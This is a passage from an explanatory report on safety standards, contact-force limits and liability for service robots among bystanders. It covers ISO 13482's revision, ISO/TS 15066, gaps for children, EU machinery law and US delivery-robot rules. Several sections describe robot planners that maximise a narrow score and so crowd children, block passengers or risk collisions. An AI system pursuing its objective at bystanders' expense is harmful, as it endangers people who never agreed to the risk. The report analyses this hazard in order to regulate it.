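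The choice between performance levels d and e depends on whether the engineer expects a bystander to avoid the robot. An engineer will pick d when picturing an adult who steps aside, and e when picturing a toddler. The allowed failure rate is ten times lower for e, so this judgement affects a child much as the size of a collision penalty does.

These rates also cover only failures of the safety function. A laser scanner that scans a single plane can be working correctly when its beam passes over a crawling baby, so the stop function can meet level e and the robot can still hit the baby. The draft covers object sensing under a separate heading, where the manufacturer has to consider this hazard.

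### Limits that hold for any objective

A manufacturer can go through all these steps without knowing what the planner's score contains. The draft's chapter on control systems covers how the robot stops, where it may move, its speed, how it senses objects, its stability and the force it applies. Each of these functions can override the planner.

Some navigation rewards favor a robot risking a collision with a child over giving up. With speed and separation monitoring, such a robot could still choose the risky path, but it would slow down and stop before it reached the child. The size of the reward would not affect where it stopped.

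Inside the limits, the planner is free to follow its score, so the robot vacuum could still crowd the child on the carpet.

The current edition, ISO 13482:2014, comes closest to addressing a robot's objective in a clause on wrong decisions by autonomous robots. The manufacturer can either make such decisions rarer or limit the harm they do. Limiting the harm works regardless of how the robot scores its actions. Making wrong decisions rarer requires a definition of "wrong", and a manufacturer who bases that definition on a narrow objective can miss harmful decisions. The scrubber that squeezed past a shopper had picked the movement with the highest score, so an engineer who tested its decisions against that score would have found no error.

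### ISO 13482 and its unfinished revision

The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, which it divides into mobile servants, machines that physically assist people, and machines that carry people. Its committee wrote it more for homes and care than for malls, but makers of other service robots have also used it.

Work on the revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. National standards bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it in the approval phase.

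The 2014 edition was very probably still current in early October 2026. A bulletin from ISO (2026) lists the revision neither among the final drafts that went out to a vote in July 2026 nor among the standards published that month. Voting on the other final drafts generally ran for about eight weeks, so a vote on the revision that opened at the start of August would have closed in late September at the earliest. Intertek, the testing company that published *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", but the webinar's name doesn't prove that the standard is out.

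The revised standard would cover service robots in both personal and professional use. The committee removed the clauses on machines that carry people and added clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. The lift clauses might have helped the man whom a hospital robot nearly knocked down as it turned round in a lift.

The 2024 draft still leaves out several of the robots that bystanders are most likely to meet:

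| Robot | Position under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Restaurant delivery robot | Covered |
| Mall security robot | Covered, unless it counts as a military or "public force" robot |
| Pavement delivery robot | Covered, unless it falls under a separate standard for self-driving cargo transporters; no requirements for road traffic |
| Dancing humanoid | Covered, unless it is a toy |
| Supermarket scrubber | Excluded where IEC 63327 applies |
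| Home vacuum | Excluded where IEC 60335-2-2 applies |
| Any robot made before publication | Excluded |

A shop that sells ISO's final draft lists household vacuums and lawn mowers among the draft's applications, but the scope of the 2024 draft contradicts this. A supplier who relied on the shop's summary could test a vacuum against the wrong document.

The draft's lack of road traffic rules matters most for delivery robots. A robot could meet every requirement in the draft and still misread a red light, as the one in Tallinn did. The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (5.6 metres per second). This cutoff only defines the draft's scope, and it is almost twice the highest speed in the crash tests with the child dummy, so a manufacturer still has to find a much lower limit for driving near people.

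### Contact limits taken from adults

Power and force limiting means designing and controlling a robot so that contact stays below set force and pressure limits. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It distinguishes lasting contact, where the robot clamps a body part against something, from brief contact, where the body part can move away. These are some of its force limits in newtons (N):

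| Part of the body | Lasting contact | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No value |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No value |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N |

A force of 130 N on the shin is about the same as a 13 kg weight resting on it. The specification has no value for a brief blow to the head because designers should prevent such contact wherever they reasonably can.

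There are also limits on pressure, since a narrow edge hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. Researchers obtained the pressure limits by pressing on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits come from a review of earlier studies and are meant to prevent minor injuries such as bruises.

IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The new editions incorporate the contents of ISO/TS 15066, so the contact limits are now part of a full standard, though still one for factories.

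The specification also has a formula for turning a force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. In a brief contact, the spring has to absorb the energy of the collision, so

*F*²/(2*k*) = *μv*²/2, and therefore *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

Here *F* is the force limit, *v* is the closing speed and *μ* is the reduced mass of robot and body part, as in the model of head impacts. For the lower leg, *k* is 60,000 newtons per metre and the mass to use is 75 kg, because a standing person's whole weight is behind the leg. With a rigid 60 kg robot, *μ* is 33 kg and the speed limit is 0.18 metres per second. For the chest, which is softer, the limit is 0.36 metres per second.

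The formula was meant for robot arms, so these figures are rough for a machine on wheels. They suggest that a heavy service robot moving at 1 metre per second is going more than five times as fast as the formula allows for contact with an adult's shin. It would have to detect the person and brake almost to a standstill before contact, or have a cover soft enough to lower *k* a great deal.

### Why the limits don't fit children

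One problem with the pressure limits is that they have no direct basis for children, because no one measured how much pressure causes children pain.

In the crash tests, the robot struck the child dummy's head at a height near the top of an adult's leg. A designer who checks a part at that height against adult limits may allow a brief force of 440 N on the thigh. But the same part would strike a child's head, where the specification allows no such blow.

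Adapting the formula for a child can also make matters worse. If an engineer enters the child dummy's 15 kg instead of 75 kg, the reduced mass falls to 12 kg and the permitted speed for a blow to the lower leg rises from 0.18 to 0.31 metres per second. The formula allows the higher speed because a lighter body is pushed away more easily, which reduces the force. But the child falls over when pushed, and in the crash tests the floor was often more dangerous than the robot. A proper limit for children would need their own force and stiffness values and an allowance for the fall.

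The ISO 13482 draft includes a footnote telling manufacturers who use certain standards containing body data to consider whether the figures fit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". Engineers use one of these standards, ISO 13855, to work out how far from a machine its sensors must detect someone. The standard assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

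For the example robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second, that assumption gives a detection distance of 2.7 metres. For a child running at 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3.1 metres. The footnote requires manufacturers to consider the 40-centimetre difference but gives no other figure to use. It also refers to the robot's intended users, so a careless manufacturer might leave out a toddler in a supermarket, who isn't one.

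### Cleaners, entertainers and humanoids

Commercial floor-cleaning robots have their own standard, IEC 63327, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers automatic machines that sweep, scrub or otherwise treat floors in commercial buildings. A floor scrubber and a restaurant robot of the same weight may therefore work in the same food court under different standards. Separate standards make sense for cleaning hazards such as brushes and wet floors, but a child who runs in front of either robot needs the same protection.

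UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. These categories include museum guides and robots that perform for an audience, which fit poorly into a standard for personal care.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively balance, such as walking humanoids. It applies to industrial mobile robots, so it would protect warehouse workers sooner than spectators at a mall. ISO's bulletin shows no progress on the standard in July 2026.

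The same bulletin does list a new standard, ISO 18646-5, published that month, which sets out ways to measure how well legged robots walk. Good results may mean fewer falls, but they don't show what happens to somebody standing next to the robot when it falls.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies published since 2021, reports that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concern physical safety. Far fewer cover standards or ethical and social issues, so a committee that wanted to limit how much a robot may frighten a child would have little research to draw on.

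ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 25874), which sets out safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. In April 2026 it was a working draft, an early stage at which much can still change. Its scope describes an industrial environment as a workplace where the public has no access or only restricted access, and notes that people of "any age or ability" may use service robots. That is a better starting point for protecting children than the healthy adult assumed in ISO/TS 15066. But the draft excludes commercial floor cleaners and robots that ISO 13482 or ISO 10218 already covers. It would therefore directly affect only robots that fit neither standard, unless later editions of those standards adopt its requirements.

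Even the general method is under revision. A third draft of the new ISO 12100 was out for a vote until 14 September 2026.

### What the standards leave out

The scope of the ISO 13482 draft is "limited primarily to human safety". None of its headings concerns a robot that drives through a queue, blocks a dropped kerb or separates a mother from her child. A robot may block a doorway because its safety function requires it to stop there.

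In some cases a manufacturer could still treat an obstruction as a hazard. A risk assessment that included people stranded in the road, like the wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, would have to cover robots that stop on ramps. But the engineer would first have to recognize this danger, which is easy to miss because the robot doesn't touch the person and the car that might hit her belongs to somebody else.

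The draft gives intimidation a little more attention. It has one heading for mental stress and another for people's awareness of the robot, and a manufacturer could use both to address a robot that approaches shoppers unnoticed. Fear has no numerical limit comparable to the force limits for a blow to the shin, so a test laboratory can't easily reject a robot for being frightening. The research on comfort suggests some usable limits, such as one on the time left before a collision, although comfort varied a good deal between people.

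The draft leaves a different gap for spectators at shows, because its requirements are for manufacturers and suppliers. The organiser of a mall show decides where the children stand and which kick the robot performs, and the rental company decides who holds the remote control. In a factory, the second part of ISO 10218 covers the installed robot together with its workplace, so somebody has to assess the fence as well as the robot arm.

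A similar rule for shows could simply require the organiser to measure how far the robot can reach, add the distance it might drift or fall, and put a solid barrier at that distance. A humanoid 1.3 metres tall that could drift half a metre would need a gap of about 2 metres, depending on its reach. At Xiangyang, such a rule would have kept the girl away from the robot even with the same operator at the controls.

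### Machinery law in Europe

In the European Union, a company may not sell a machine that fails the essential safety requirements in machinery law. These requirements protect any "exposed person", which means anyone in the danger zone, so they cover a shopper near a floor-scrubbing robot as well as the robot's owner. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes children playing with a robot's sensors, since many such cases have been recorded.

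The Machinery Directive of 2006 still contains these requirements, but Regulation 2023/1230 replaces it from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires manufacturers to consider psychological stress as well as contact when people and machines share a space. This brings intimidation into binding law, though only in general terms.

The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain machines whose safety functions use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot whose emergency stop relies on a machine-learned system for detecting people might need such an assessment. It is debatable whether the rule covers a system that is trained in the laboratory and never changes afterwards. Most other manufacturers may assess their own robots.

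The law leaves most numerical limits to standards. If the EU's Official Journal cites a standard for a law, authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can prove safety in other ways, but that takes more work. A voluntary standard, including its omissions, can therefore shape nearly every robot on the market. The European version of the service-robot draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has annexes that link it to both the old directive and the new regulation.

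### Delivery robots as pedestrians

Several American states cover delivery robots in their traffic laws. Florida gives a robot on a pavement or crossing the rights and duties of a pedestrian. The robot must also give way to human pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic.

The second duty covers social goals that the robot standards leave out. A robot parked on a dropped kerb could break Florida's rule without touching anyone. A court or police officer applies the word "unreasonably" after the event, but a planner can't optimise it directly, so the designer has to turn it into something the software can check in advance.

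A Pennsylvania law from 2020, the year after the incident with the wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, also treats delivery robots as pedestrians. It allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour (5.4 metres per second) in pedestrian areas. An empty robot at both limits has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, more than twelve times as much as the 60 kg robot in the fastest crash tests. With the reaction time and brakes of the example robot, it would need almost 9 metres to stop.

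Few companies would drive such a machine that fast past a school, and most robots on pavements today are smaller and slower. Still, the legal maximum protects people very little. Comparing robots to pedestrians is useful for deciding who goes first at a crossing, but no pedestrian weighs 250 kg and runs at that speed. Robots also differ from pedestrians in how they brake and in their ability to tell that a stranger needs the ramp.

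Chicago has allowed delivery robots on its pavements under a pilot permit programme. A city can make accident reports a condition of such permits, which would supply the injury counts that are missing almost everywhere.

### Who pays for an injury

An injured bystander can usually seek compensation by arguing either that somebody was careless, such as the operator of a dancing robot, or that the robot was defective. Which argument is stronger depends on the cause of the accident. If the robot maximizes a score that ignores people, or its scanner misses babies, that points to a design defect. Carelessness is easier to argue in the Xiangyang case, where the operator made a mistake.

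Under China's Civil Code, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product, and the manager of a public venue or the organiser of a public event is liable for failing to keep people safe. If an organiser lets children stand too close to a robot at a show and one is hurt, the child's family can therefore make a claim against the organiser without proving what went wrong inside the robot.

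Harm is harder to prove a company liable for when no one was controlling the robot. The company has the logs and video, as in the dispute over the toddler in Palo Alto, while the victim has little evidence beyond the injury. A new EU product liability directive, 2024/2853, makes proof easier for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive covers software and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage, so it could apply if a robot frightens someone badly enough to put them in hospital.

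Compensation works like a collision penalty in the company's own objective. In Xiangyang the family claimed 150,000 yuan, according to Yicai. If an extra steward to keep children back cost 500 yuan a show and prevented every such injury, an organiser who cared only about money would hire one when the chance of an injury at each show was above 1 in 300. If only half of the injured children's families made a claim, that threshold would double to 1 in 150. Bad publicity would add to the organiser's losses, and insurance may lower what the organiser pays directly.

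Minor harms have almost no effect in this calculation. A shopper who jumps out of a scrubber's way and fifty travellers who each lose five seconds at a gate have nothing worth suing for. An airport could, for example, write its contract to pay the supplier less for any shift in which a robot blocked passengers. If someone at the airport recorded these incidents, the supplier would have a reason to make the robot's objective account for blocking passengers.
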